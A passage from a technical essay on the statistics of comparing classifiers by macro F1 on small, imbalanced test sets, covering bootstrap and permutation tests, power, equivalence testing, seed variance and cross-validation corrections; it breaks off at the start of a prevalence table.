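Balanced accuracy had 23 failures, 18 of them on the skin images and the digestive-tract images with a two-image class. Coverage in those 18 cases ranged from 8% to 62%. Many of the models scored close to chance, so the results partly reflect bad classifiers. The "true" score for the two-image class is also based on a smoothed version of two images, and a real population might behave differently.

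Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated F1 for a class with 10% of the items, using test sets of 30 to 500 items. The simulations combined six values of precision with six of recall, all between 0.50 and 0.95, and used 1,000 test sets per combination and 2,000 resamples per test set. The percentile interval rarely reached 90% coverage on test sets of 30 to 100 items, and it often fell short of 95% on test sets of 100 to 300 items.

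With 30 items, the class has three examples on average, so poor coverage is expected. The result for 100 to 300 items is more worrying, because published test sets often have only 10 to 30 examples of the rarest class. These figures do not apply directly to macro F1, though, because the errors of several classes partly average out.

### Stratified resampling and positive weights

A stratified bootstrap resamples within each class, drawing 150, 40 and 10 items for the three classes of the worked example. Every class in the test set therefore appears in every resample, and 0/0 never arises for it. The method treats the class counts as fixed in advance, which is right if a researcher set out to collect ten items of class 3. If the test set is a random draw from its source, the counts would vary between test sets, and the stratified interval leaves out this variation.

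Omitting stratification matters little here. Stratifying lowers the standard error of A's class-3 F1 from 0.130 to 0.124. It leaves the standard error of the difference between A and B at 0.031, because both systems are scored on the same class counts.

A stratified bootstrap understates the variance within a class, and the error is largest for the smallest classes. Drawing T items with replacement from a class of T reduces the variance by a factor of (T−1)/T. The loss is 10% for ten items, a third for three, and all of it for one. Suppose class 3 had a single item, which B labels correctly and A does not, and the systems agreed everywhere else. Every stratified resample would contain that item, so B would lead in all of them and the interval would exclude zero. On the same data, the permutation test gives a p-value of 1, and an ordinary bootstrap finds no significant difference because it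 omits the item in 37% of resamples.

Random positive weights have the same flaw. In the Bayesian bootstrap, each test item gets a random weight above zero instead of a whole-number count, so every item stays in every resample. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) studies such weights for averages of 2 to 20 observations, where they keep a studentised statistic finite. They would also keep F1 defined. But if A and B disagree on only one item and B is right, B leads under any set of positive weights. In a test on a difference, the ordinary bootstrap is cautious because its resamples can omit the decisive items. Always keeping those items removes that caution, which can be worse than the undefined F1 it prevents.

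### Pseudo-counts

Anglin's remedy is to add one invented item to each cell of the two-class confusion matrix (true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative) and then bootstrap the enlarged test set. This brought coverage to about 95% in almost all the simulated conditions and did better than the percentile interval in all of them.

The invented items pull F1 towards 0.5, lowering A's class-3 score from 0.600 to 0.583 and B's from 0.727 to 0.692. All of Anglin's populations had an F1 of at least 0.5, so the pull always extended the interval downwards, as needed when a score is high by luck. Rare classes in macro-F1 comparisons often have a true F1 of 0.2 or 0.3, where the pull is upwards and makes a lucky high score worse.

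Extending the method to several classes and two systems also requires some choices. With k classes, adding one item per cell pulls each class score towards 1/k. A paired test uses a table with a cell for each combination of true class, A's label and B's label. With three classes, the table has 27 cells, and the systems disagree in 18 of them. Adding one item to each cell would add 18 invented disagreements to the five real ones and hide any difference between A and B.

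Smaller pseudo-counts might still help. The bootstrap failed for A and G because some test sets contained none of the class-3 items on which G beats A, and pseudo-counts add such items back. Nobody appears to have tested this, and choosing the size of the pseudo-counts would require simulation.

### Corrected percentiles

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval keeps the ordinary resamples but changes which percentiles mark its ends. Each usual end, z = −1.96 or +1.96 on the normal scale, becomes

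z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z))

Here z₀ corrects for bias, based on the share of resamples that score below the observed value. The acceleration, a, measures skewness, based on the scores obtained by leaving out one test item at a time. If both are zero, the ends of the interval are the usual 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* finds that BCa intervals have better coverage than percentile intervals for F1 on small test sets. Anglin finds that BCa also improves coverage for simple proportions such as recall, but not enough when the sample is small and the proportion is high. Owen reports that BCa intervals for an average very often fall far short of their stated coverage in samples of up to 20. A rare class's F1 depends mostly on a sample of about that size.

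Researchers already use BCa intervals in this range. *Decoupling Parcellation from Classification* (Zou, Guo and Xi, 2026) compares ways of detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans on 81 test subjects, and reports BCa intervals instead of formal tests. If the test set has the same proportion of Alzheimer's patients as the full data, about 19 of the 81 have the disease. An F1 of 0.85 would then have a standard error of about 0.06, which is 20 times the 0.003 gap between the best scores of two of the methods.

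BCa can make the bootstrap interval for a difference less conservative. Suppose A and B disagree on three rare-class items, B is right on all three, and nothing else affects the gap. B's lead disappears in 4.9% of resamples, so the percentile interval includes zero. The resampled leads have a long upper tail, with an acceleration a of about 0.10 and a bias correction z₀ of about 0.09 (counting half of the tied resamples as lower). BCa moves the lower end from the 2.5th to roughly the 6.7th percentile, and the interval then excludes zero. Yet if two interchangeable systems disagree on exactly three such items, all three favour the same system a quarter of the time.

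### Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution for the unknown rates, updates it with the test counts, and gives a range for F1 or a probability that one system is better. Cyril Goutte and Eric Gaussier proposed such a model for F1 in 2005. The simplest prior is equivalent to adding Anglin's pseudo-items to the counts. With one added to each cell, J for A's class 3 follows a beta distribution with parameters 7 and 10, and the 95% range for F1 is 0.33 to 0.78, compared with 0.35 to 0.81 for the Wilson interval. The model also gives a sensible range for perfect scores, such as 0.44 to 0.97 for H's three out of three.

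*A Bayesian hierarchical model for comparing average F1 scores* (2016) extends the approach to micro and macro F1 and to comparisons between classifiers. Its stated advantage over significance tests is a more comprehensive comparison. A Bayesian model can estimate the probability that the new system is better, which Yeh said is what researchers usually want to know. That probability doesn't show how often the model's estimates would mislead in repeated samples.

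Hierarchical models generally estimate each class's rates partly from those of the other classes. This makes the estimates for rare classes more stable but can make them too optimistic, since systems often handle rare classes worst. A model that treats the two systems' confusion matrices as separate ignores the pairing between their predictions, so it loses power just as any other test that assumes independent systems does.

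### What coverage for one score implies for a difference

Because a 95% interval for the difference between two systems doubles as a 5% test, its error rate under equal macro F1 is one minus its coverage there. So coverage figures for a difference would directly answer the question of validity, but most of the evidence is about single scores:

| Method | Simulated on |
|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | Single scores, including macro F1; differences in one class's F1 (Keller, Bengio and Wong) |
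| BCa bootstrap | Single scores, including macro F1 |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap | Single F1 scores with two classes |
| Delta method | Single macro-F1 scores; differences in one class's F1, without the covariance term |
| Stratified bootstrap | No simulation for macro F1 found |

Hsu and colleagues also simulated interval coverage for the difference between two F1 scores, but with two classes and independent systems. They simulated a very small class only for single classifiers.

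Some causes of poor coverage largely disappear in the difference between two systems' scores. The bias mostly cancels, as it does for A and B. Skewness can cancel too, because the difference between two interchangeable systems is symmetric around zero even if each score is highly skewed. A bootstrap that covers a single macro F1 only 85% of the time could therefore have an error rate below 5% for the difference. Keller, Bengio and Wong saw similarly conservative results when they compared two similar models.

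A's class-3 score depends on the 14 items that belong to class 3 or that A puts there, but the comparison with B depends mainly on two items. A test set may therefore be large enough to estimate each system's score reasonably well and still contain too few disagreements to compare them. A class that both systems get entirely right, or entirely wrong, contributes a difference of zero to every resample and every shuffle. But if the class has only ten items, two perfect scores are compatible with population F1 scores as far apart as 0.82 and 1, a gap of six points in three-class macro F1.

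## How large a difference can a small, imbalanced test set detect?

A two-sided 5% test rejects when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test would fail to reject on half of all test sets. The minimum detectable difference is the true difference at which the test rejects 80% of the time, the usual target for power. It is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

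If two systems' scores have the same standard error s and a correlation r, Yeh's formula gives their difference a standard error of s√(2(1−r)). A's macro F1 has a standard error of 0.047, ignoring covariance between classes. If a rival has the same standard error, the minimum detectable difference is 13 points of macro F1 when r is 0.5 and about 8 points when r is 0.8. Including the covariances raises these figures to 14 and 9. The standard error of the difference between A and B, calculated directly, is 0.031, which gives a minimum detectable difference of 8.7 points.

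A misses four of the ten class-3 items. A system that got those four right and otherwise copied A would gain 8.4 points, which is still below the 8.7. Significance under the permutation test requires at least six disagreements, so on this test set no improvement to A's class-3 recall alone can reach it.

### Rare-class examples and total examples

As the variance formula showed, extra test items make a class's F1 more certain only if they belong to the class or receive its label. *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods* (2025) fixed a simulated classifier's recall at 0.7 and varied how common each class was. As a class became more common, its observed recall strayed from 0.7 less often, because recall is calculated only from the class's own items. The observed false-alarm rate then strayed more often, because it is calculated from all the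 other items.

Hsu and colleagues built a power calculation for F1, called psF1, from the same two counts. The number of positives (items in the class of interest) that the system finds follows a binomial distribution, with recall as the success rate. The number of false alarms follows another binomial distribution over the negatives (all other items), with its rate set so that the average F1 matches the chosen precision and recall. The program computes F1 for every combination of the two counts and adds up the probabilities of combinations that give the same score. To compare two systems, it multiplies their probabilities to get the distribution of the difference in F1. Power is the total probability of the differences that would be significant under the test.

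In the simulation described earlier, Hsu and colleagues gave two independent systems F1 scores of 0.615 and 0.720, a gap of about 10 points. The fuller results, from 1,000 runs per setting, are:

| Test items | Positives | Power of psF1 | Power of the permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | 87% | 85% |
| 100 | 40 | 47% | 45% |
| 50 | 20 | 26% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 19% | 19% |

The more elaborate test has almost the same power as the simpler one. The number of positives matters far more than the choice of test. With 20 positives, neither test detects a 10-point gap more than about a quarter of the time, and adding 950 negatives slightly lowers the detection rate.

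The extra negatives don't increase power because the simulation holds precision fixed. The better system finds 18 of the 20 positives and raises 12 false alarms in either test set, but 12 false alarms among 980 negatives vary more from sample to sample than 12 among 30. The standard error of the difference, estimated by the delta method, is 0.077 with 50 items and 0.090 with 1,000, which accounts for the lower power of the larger set. Because precision is fixed, the rows also describe different classifiers. The better system wrongly flags 40% of the negatives in the 50-item test set and 1.2% in the 1,000-item one. A single classifier tested on a population with more negatives would have lower precision and F1.

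By the same approximation, detecting this gap with 80% power takes about 86 positives if positives make up 40% of the items. If they make up 2%, it takes about 116 positives, and therefore about 5,800 test items.

Some differences can be detected with very few positives, though. Hsu and colleagues applied psF1 to a study of 15,841 pregnancies, 38 of them with Down's syndrome. A blood test found all 38 with nine false alarms, for an F1 of 0.894. Standard screening found 30 with 854 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.065. They calculate that a tenth of the sample, with four cases, would have given 98% power at the 0.1% level. Most of the F1 gap comes from false alarms among the many healthy pregnancies. A shortage of positives is a bigger problem when systems differ mainly in which rare items they find, as A and B do.

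### The cost of assuming independence

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of independent predictions may fail, particularly when one classifier is an improved version of the other, and that making this assumption can reduce power. If the two F1 scores in the 100-item setting had a correlation of 0.5, a paired test would have about 77% power instead of 48%, according to a delta-method approximation. Researchers who use the psF1 figures to plan a comparison of similar systems will therefore collect more data than they need, and if they also use psF1 as the test, they will lose much of the power that pairing provides.

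The simulations also leave some doubt about type I error, though Hsu and colleagues report that all the methods controlled it well. In their single-classifier runs, the null meant that both precision and recall matched the target. For two classifiers they say only that the null was true, so it isn't clear whether any pair had equal F1 but different precision and recall.

That case matters because psF1's null distribution gives both systems the same precision and recall. In the earlier pair, both systems have an F1 of 0.6, but one has precision 0.9 and recall 0.45 and the other has the reverse. If the systems are independent and the test set has 100 positives among 1,000 items, the error rate of a 5% test is about 5.8% by the delta method. That excess is small for a fairly extreme pair, so the independence assumption is the bigger worry.

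### Adding rare examples

The standard error falls with the square root of the test-set size, so halving the minimum detectable difference takes four times as many items. For systems that differ as A and B do:

| Test items | Class-3 items | Minimum detectable difference in macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 8.7 points |
| 400 | 20 | 6.1 points |
| 800 | 40 | 4.3 points |
| 1,600 | 80 | 3.1 points |
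| 3,200 | 160 | 2.2 points |

Going from 200 items to 800 adds 30 class-3 items and 570 others, and halves the minimum detectable difference between A and B. Adding only about 39 class-3 items, for a total of 49, would also halve it, which may be useful if labelling is expensive.

But collecting extra items only from class 3 changes the scores. If A keeps a recall of 0.6, it finds about 29 of the 49 class-3 items, while its false alarms stay at four. Its class-3 precision rises from 0.60 to 0.88 and its class-3 F1 from 0.60 to 0.71, though the system is the same. B's lead in macro F1 grows from 3.2 points to 4.3. To recover the scores for the original class mix, a researcher has to weight each class-3 item by 10/49. The figure of 39 extra items assumes this weighting.

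Extra class-3 items also don't improve the estimate of false alarms, which come from the other two classes. With weighting, the standard error of A's class-3 F1 would fall from 0.124 to 0.059 at best, however many class-3 items the researcher added. The method works for A and B because both make the same four false alarms in class 3. Comparing two systems that differ in their false alarms also requires more items from the common classes.

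### Significant results from weak tests

Low power also distorts the differences that do reach significance. With a standard error of 0.031, only an observed lead above 6.1 points is significant. If the true lead is 3 points, every significant result in favour of the better system at least doubles it. The normal approximation gives the following:

| True lead | Power | Average size of the significant differences | Share of them favouring the worse system |
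|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | 7.3 points | 18% |
| 3 points | 16% | 7.7 points | 1% |
| 5 points | 36% | 8.2 points | under 0.1% |
| 8.7 points | 80% | 9.8 points | almost none |

Until power is fairly high, the average significant difference hardly depends on the true difference, so a published gain of 8 points on this test set could easily come from a true gain of 3.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) brought this problem to the attention of language-processing researchers in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. Following Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, they call an exaggerated difference a type M (magnitude) error and a difference with the wrong sign a type S (sign) error. In their example, two models agree on 90% of 500 test items and differ in accuracy by two percentage points. McNemar's test has about 25% power, and the significant results overstate the gain by a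 factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1.

Card and colleagues also estimated minimum detectable differences for GLUE, then a standard benchmark of language-understanding tasks. For the paraphrase recognition task, which had 1,725 test items, the minimum detectable difference was 1.62 points of accuracy, while papers claiming a new best result reported an average gain of 0.63 points. For the largest task, with 390,965 items, the minimum detectable difference was 0.11 points. They estimated that only 46% of 57 claimed improvements had adequate power. These figures are for accuracy, so a macro-F1 comparison with a rare class would generally need larger gains.

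Later studies found similar problems elsewhere. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, looked at benchmarks on which a language model grades answers from 0 to 5. The smallest differences they can detect range from 0.41 to 1.24 points, but the median of 60 published improvements was 0.28. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) is closer to the macro-F1 problem, as it studied a randomisation test for a measure of how differently a classifier performs on two groups of people. Power was adequate for moderate differences when the groups and outcomes were balanced, but it stayed low even with 2,000 test items when either was imbalanced.

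*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025) estimated the probability that a claimed improvement was false, and found that it exceeded 5% in 86% of classification papers. This suggests that few of the comparisons were decisive, but 5% is a low threshold, so the result doesn't mean that most of the claims were wrong.

### When no significant difference appears

The permutation test gives a p-value of 0.5 for the difference between A and B. Concluding from this that they perform equally well would be a mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, still describe this mistake as one of the most widespread in the scientific literature.

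An equivalence test requires evidence that a difference is too small to matter, rather than evidence that a difference exists. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be negligible. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. The usual procedure, TOST (two one-sided tests), rejects it if the difference is significantly above the lower margin and significantly below the upper one. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins.

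The normal approximation gives a 90% interval of −1.9 to +8.3 points for the macro-F1 difference between A and B. This interval includes zero and extends beyond both the 2-point and 5-point margins, so the test set shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

Equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting a difference of the same size. Lakens gives a sample-size formula that, for a paired comparison of systems with equal true scores, becomes

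n = (z_α + z_β/2)² · v / m²

where m is the margin and v is the variance of the per-item differences. For a 5% test with 80% power, the two z-values are 1.645 and 1.282. If A and B had equal macro F1 and the same v as now, showing equivalence within two points would take about 4,100 items, some 205 of them in class 3. Detecting a two-point lead would take about 3,750.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applied equivalence tests to language models compressed by lowering their numerical precision. Two compressed versions of one model scored 74.3% and 73.7% on 1,000 mathematics problems, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. The paper also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had stated a numerical equivalence margin in advance.

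Singh calculates that a 2-point margin requires 2,730 items for that pair, but the formula uses 0.84 where Lakens uses 1.282. With 2,730 items, the power would be about 60%, and reaching 80% power would take about 3,800 items.

Choosing the margin is the hard part. Where there is no practical basis for one, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has the power to detect. For the 200-item test set that would be about nine points of macro-F1, and a reader would learn very little from a finding that two systems are equivalent within that margin.

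If the new system is cheaper or simpler, a researcher may only need to show that it isn't much worse (non-inferiority). *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives sample-size formulas for this that cover macro F1 and allow for the correlation between systems. In a check on two-class F1 with a margin of one point, the formula gave 7,200 items, in 72 groups of 100 related items, for 80% power, and the simulated power was 80.2%.

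These conditions were favourable, however, because nearly half the items were positive and the variance estimate came from a pilot set of 200,000 items. With a pilot set the size of the worked example, the variance estimate would depend mostly on two items.

### Planning by simulation

The simulation suggested earlier for checking the bootstrap's error rate also measures power, without relying on the normal approximation. Card and colleagues describe a version of it for F1. The researcher sets the rates in the joint table to give the smallest macro-F1 lead worth detecting, rather than equal scores, and counts how often the planned test is significant in favour of the better system.

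The permutation test has much less power to distinguish A from B than the formula predicts. If their observed rates are the true rates, B leads by 3.2 points, and the normal approximation gives 18% power with 200 items. The permutation test can find a significant lead for B only if the test set contains at least six class-3 items that B gets right and A gets wrong. A test set contains two such items on average, and about 1.6% of test sets contain six or more.

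In another 1.1% of test sets, the permutation test significantly favours A. These sets contain none of the class-3 items that B gets right and at least six of the class-1 items that only A gets right. About 40% of the permutation test's significant results therefore favour the wrong system, compared with about 1% under the normal approximation.

Choosing which rates to put in is difficult. Card and colleagues recommend using validation data, the labelled examples that developers hold back for tuning. Across 144 systems submitted to a question-answering benchmark, the agreement rates between pairs of systems on the validation and test data had a correlation of 0.99. If the validation data also contain only a handful of examples of a rare class, a researcher should try a range of rates.

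Researchers should also run the simulation before testing. Card and colleagues warn that power calculated from the observed difference is only a transformation of the p-value, so the 18% power for A and B gives no information beyond the normal approximation's p-value of 0.30.

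## What sources of variation do these tests leave out?

Power calculations, like the permutation test and the bootstrap, treat the choice of test items as the only source of chance. However many items a researcher collects, the resulting p-value applies only to two already trained classifiers, tested on data from one source. Researchers usually want to claim more, for example that one training method is better than another, or that a system will also do better on data from other sources.

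### Training runs

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, which the software generates from a number called the seed. Running the same code with a different seed produces a different classifier with a different score. *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (2022) lists hardware and software frameworks as further influences and recommends training each model several times.

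The best-known measurement of this effect is by Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, who compared a method with itself. They took seven tasks that involve labelling words in sentences, such as finding names, and used a recurrent network, a design that transformers have since largely replaced. For each task they trained 100,000 copies that differed only in the seed, and split them at random into two supposedly different methods. They then ran a paired bootstrap on the F1 difference between copies from the two halves. The table shows how often the methods differed significantly at the 5% level:

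| Task | One run each | Best of 50 runs each | Means of 25 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities (ACE 2005) | 29.0% | 24.9% | 4.7% |
| Events (ACE 2005) | 34.5% | 29.1% | 4.7% |
| Phrases (CoNLL 2000) | 18.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| English names (CoNLL 2003) | 31.0% | 21.7% | 5.2% |
| German names (CoNLL 2003) | 33.2% | 25.7% | 4.8% |
| German names (GermEval 2014) | 26.8% | 16.7% | 4.9% |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 10.7% | 9.4% | 4.7% |

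The bootstrap was Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues' shifted test, which gives a one-sided p-value. If Reimers and Gurevych applied it to whichever copy was ahead, two equally good copies would differ "significantly" 10% of the time, and the TempEval result would be unremarkable. The rates for the other six tasks in the first column are well above 10%. By a normal approximation, a rate of 34.5% means that the standard deviation of the gap between two copies' population scores was 1.4 to 1.8 times the sampling error of the test set, depending on whether the baseline is 10% or 5%.

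According to Reimers and Gurevych, two trained copies of the same network often have different population F1 scores, and the bootstrap correctly detects this difference. The mistake is to conclude that the method behind the higher-scoring copy is better.

Picking the best of 50 runs on separate development data helps only a little. The correlation between a run's development score and its test score was at most 0.42, and on one task it was slightly negative. Because of chance, a strong classifier and a weak one may both get a development score of 78.

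In the last column, Reimers and Gurevych compared the means of 25 runs on each side with Welch's t-test, which allows the two sides to have different variances. The error rate was then about 5%. But all the runs label the same test items, so this comparison takes account of the seeds and leaves out the items. Roughly, the variance of the difference between two systems with k runs each is

item variance + (s_A² + s_B²)/k

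where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of each system's score across seeds. Suppose that retraining A or B shifted its macro F1 by a standard deviation of two points. The standard error from the items alone is 0.031. With one run of each system it would be 0.042, and with five runs of each about 0.034. However many runs the researcher adds, it stays close to 0.031 or above, because the test set still has ten class-3 items. A Welch test over 25 seeds would ignore that limit. It would use a standard error of 0.006, and a mean lead of 3.2 points would look overwhelming although another 200 items could reverse it.

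### Why three seeds are not enough

Few researchers can do 25 runs. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a protocol that uses three seeds. The researcher trains the old and new versions with the same three seeds and records the difference in score for each seed. The researcher can claim an improvement only if the BCa interval for the mean difference lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05. The sign-flip test is the paired permutation test with seeds in place of items.

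Du tried this on the accuracy of small image and text classifiers. On AG News, a set of news headlines, two modified versions of a text classifier gained 0.64 and 1.03 points on average. Welch's test gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003, but the sign-flip test gave 0.24 for both. The sign-flip p-value was at least 0.24 in all six comparisons with a real modification.

With d seeds, a permutation p-value cannot fall below 2/2ᵈ, which is 0.25 for three seeds. The reported 0.24 is slightly lower because the test draws sign patterns at random. A gain of 50 points would have the same p-value as a gain of one. Du expects the protocol to detect moderate gains from five seeds, but the minimum there is 0.0625, so the test needs at least six seeds to reach p < 0.05.

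The interval, by contrast, excludes zero too easily. The mean of a resample cannot fall outside the range of the three differences, so the interval excludes zero whenever all three are positive. That happens one time in eight if the new version is no better. Five of the six intervals in Du's comparisons excluded zero.

Du presents the protocol as a guard against overclaiming, but at three seeds it prevents false claims only by preventing all claims. The results also do not show that Welch's test was wrong on AG News, since the modifications may really have helped. Du checked for false positives by running comparisons with no modification, but both sides gave identical scores, so every difference was zero. Measuring the false positive rate requires different seeds on the two sides, as Reimers and Gurevych used.

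### Cross-validation folds

When a dataset is too small for a separate test set, researchers often use k-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into k parts, or folds, and test on each fold in turn after training on the others. This gives k macro-F1 scores for each system, but running a paired t-test on the k differences can be misleading.

The t-test assumes that the differences are independent, but in five-fold cross-validation any two training sets share three quarters of their items. If the dataset happens to suit system B, it will suit B in most folds. The scores then vary less than scores from five fresh datasets would, so the t-test underestimates the uncertainty in the comparison.

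Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, work out the size of the error. If each difference has variance v and any two have correlation ρ, then

- the variance of their mean is v·(ρ + (1−ρ)/k)
- the t-test's estimate of it is, on average, v·(1−ρ)/k

The ratio of the first to the second is 1 + kρ/(1−ρ), which grows with the number of scores. Nobody can estimate ρ reliably from one dataset, so Nadeau and Bengio replace ρ/(1−ρ) with the size of the test part divided by the size of the training part. The corrected variance of the mean is

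(1/k + n_test/n_train) · s²

where s² is the sample variance of the differences. The last column below shows how often an ordinary 5% t-test would reject a true null if ρ had the value that the correction assumes:

| Design | Ordinary factor, 1/k | Corrected factor | Actual rejection rate of the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 folds | 0.200 | 0.450 | 14% |
| 10 folds | 0.100 | 0.211 | 15% |
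| 5 folds, repeated 3 times | 0.067 | 0.317 | 34% |
| 10 folds, repeated 10 times | 0.010 | 0.121 | 57% |

Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits makes the ordinary test worse, because it adds scores without adding data. The corrected factor stays above n_test/n_train however many splits are used.

Nadeau and Bengio checked this by drawing 500 datasets of 300 items each from 20,000 examples of letters and comparing a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The ordinary test on repeated random splits rejected a true null hypothesis far more often than its stated 10%. The corrected test's rejection rate was at or slightly below its stated level in the usual settings.

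The correction assumes, as an approximation, that a system's error on an item depends on the item and the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contains. Under that assumption, scores are correlated only because random splits reuse some of the same test items. Plain k-fold cross-validation never tests an item twice, so by the same reasoning the correlation would be zero and no correction would be needed. In practice the training sets overlap and the correlation is probably not zero, but for k-fold the formula is a rule of thumb. The R package correctR (*Corrected test statistics for comparing machine learning models on correlated samples*) nevertheless offers versions for k-fold and repeated k-fold as well as random splits. The derivation also concerns average errors, so applying the correction to macro F1 goes beyond what was derived.

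The correction can change a paper's conclusion. Gören, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of nutrient-based NOVA food classification under profile-separated nested validation*, used nutrients to predict how heavily processed a food is. They ran five-fold cross-validation three times on 2,484 foods in four classes, the smallest with 50 foods. Gradient boosting, their best method, led a random forest by 2.6 points of macro F1. The corrected test gave t = 1.34 and p = 0.20, but without the correction, t would have been about 2.9 and p about 0.01. Their 95% interval for gradient boosting's macro F1, 0.798 to 0.831, does not include the correction, which would widen it to about 0.78 to 0.85.

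In *Domain-Aware and Multi-Scale Deep Learning Framework for Sperm Morphology Classification*, Gul, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) also applied the corrected test to accuracy over five folds, explaining that overlapping training sets make the ordinary test understate the variance. But they used the test folds to decide when to stop training, which they warn biases the scores. Adjusting the variance does not remove this bias.

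Islam, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection*, still ran ordinary paired t-tests on fold macro-F1 scores, without the correction. Their p-values for F1 range from 0.0014 to 0.0079. The correction would raise the largest to about 0.03 with five folds and just under 0.05 with ten, so the differences would probably remain significant, but by a much smaller margin.

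### Averaging fold scores or pooling the counts

A researcher can get one F1 score from cross-validation by computing F1 in each fold and averaging the results, or by adding up the counts over all folds and computing F1 once. The two methods agree for accuracy when the folds are equal in size, but not for F1, because the pooled score is an average of the fold scores weighted by P+T (predicted positives plus actual positives), and P differs between folds.

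Suppose that A's results in the worked example came from five-fold cross-validation, with two class-3 items per fold. A finds six of the ten and raises four false alarms, which gives a pooled F1 of 0.60. One possible arrangement is:

| Fold | Class-3 items found (of 2) | False alarms | Class-3 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
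| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The average is 0.52. Other arrangements can give an average above the pooled score, but the average is more often below it because F1 is biased downward in small samples. This bias is inversely proportional to P+T, which is 20 for the pooled data and 4 in a typical fold. It therefore grows from −0.012 to about −0.06, or two points of macro-F1. If a class has fewer items than there are folds, some folds contain none of them, and the score also depends on how the software handles 0/0.

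*Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022) found that averaging macro-F1 scores across folds produced a clear negative bias of this kind for a system that recognises brief facial expressions, and credits Forman and Scholz with showing the effect earlier. Pooling is better for reporting a score. A researcher can also run a permutation test or bootstrap on the pooled labels, but the test then treats the k trained models as one system, and the fold-to-fold differences in training become part of the noise between items.

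### Several items from one person

Yeh (2000) left dependence between test items for later work, and test sets still often contain many texts by one author or many images of one patient. A classifier that misclassifies one text by an author will often misclassify another, so a second text by the same author adds less information than a text by someone new.

Survey statisticians use the design effect to measure how much precision is lost when several items come from the same person. If each person contributes m items, it equals 1 + ρ(m−1), where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between people. Anglin simulated F1 intervals with independent texts, then ran a second simulation with texts nested in people. Each person had their own probability of a correct classification, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes ρ about 0.11. The samples had between 5 and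 50 people.

With about 30 texts per person, an interval that treated the texts as independent contained the true value only about 65% of the time. This is close to the 66% expected from the design effect of 4.2, which makes the true standard error about twice the assumed one and the interval about half as wide as it should be. With about three texts per person, the design effect is only 1.2, and coverage was about 92%.

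The remedy is to resample people instead of texts, and Anglin compared two ways to do this. The cluster bootstrap draws people with replacement and keeps all of each person's texts. The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the texts within each drawn person. Anglin prefers the cluster bootstrap when each person has about three texts and the hierarchical one when each has about 30, both with pseudo-counts. With 20 people and 30 texts each, the cluster bootstrap's confidence intervals contained the true value 91.7% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap.

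The hierarchical bootstrap's extra resampling step counts most of the variation within people twice. In Anglin's set-up, this adds about 48% to the variance at three texts per person, which makes the intervals too wide. At 30 texts it adds about 20%, which roughly offsets the bootstrap's tendency to understate variance when there are few people. The hierarchical bootstrap's good result may therefore be partly due to two errors that happen to offset each other, and may not carry over to other settings. Anglin also simulated a simple proportion, such as recall, not F1.

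For a paired comparison, the permutation test should swap the labels on all of an author's texts together, much as Chinchor and colleagues swapped whole messages. The effect on a rare class can be large. Suppose one author wrote the two class-3 items that decide the comparison of A and B. Their labels would always be swapped together, so every set of swaps would give a gap at least as large as the observed one, and the p-value would rise from 0.5 to 1. If the test set had 100 authors with two texts each, a cluster bootstrap would leave that author out of 37% of resamples, and B would have no lead in those.

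Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, say that, as a general rule, the independent unit must match what will be new when people use the classifier. If the classifier will be used on new patients, 600 recordings from 30 patients count as 30 units. Repeating the cross-validation more times does not fix a wrong choice of unit, because every repetition uses the same unit.

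Dependence can also inflate the scores themselves if one person's items appear in both the training and the test data. Gören and colleagues avoided a version of this by keeping foods with identical nutrient values in the same fold. Gul and colleagues used 3,000 image patches from 17 men, but the public dataset does not record which patch came from whom, so no one can group the patches by person.

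### A different class mix

F1 depends on how common a class is, even if the classifier's behaviour within each class stays the same. Let π be the prevalence of the class (its share of all items), r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of other items that the system wrongly puts in the class. Then

F1 = 2πr / (πr + (1−π)f + π)

Take a system with recall 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and a more cautious one with recall 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.01:

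| Prevalence of the class | F1, recall 0.8 | F1, recall 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
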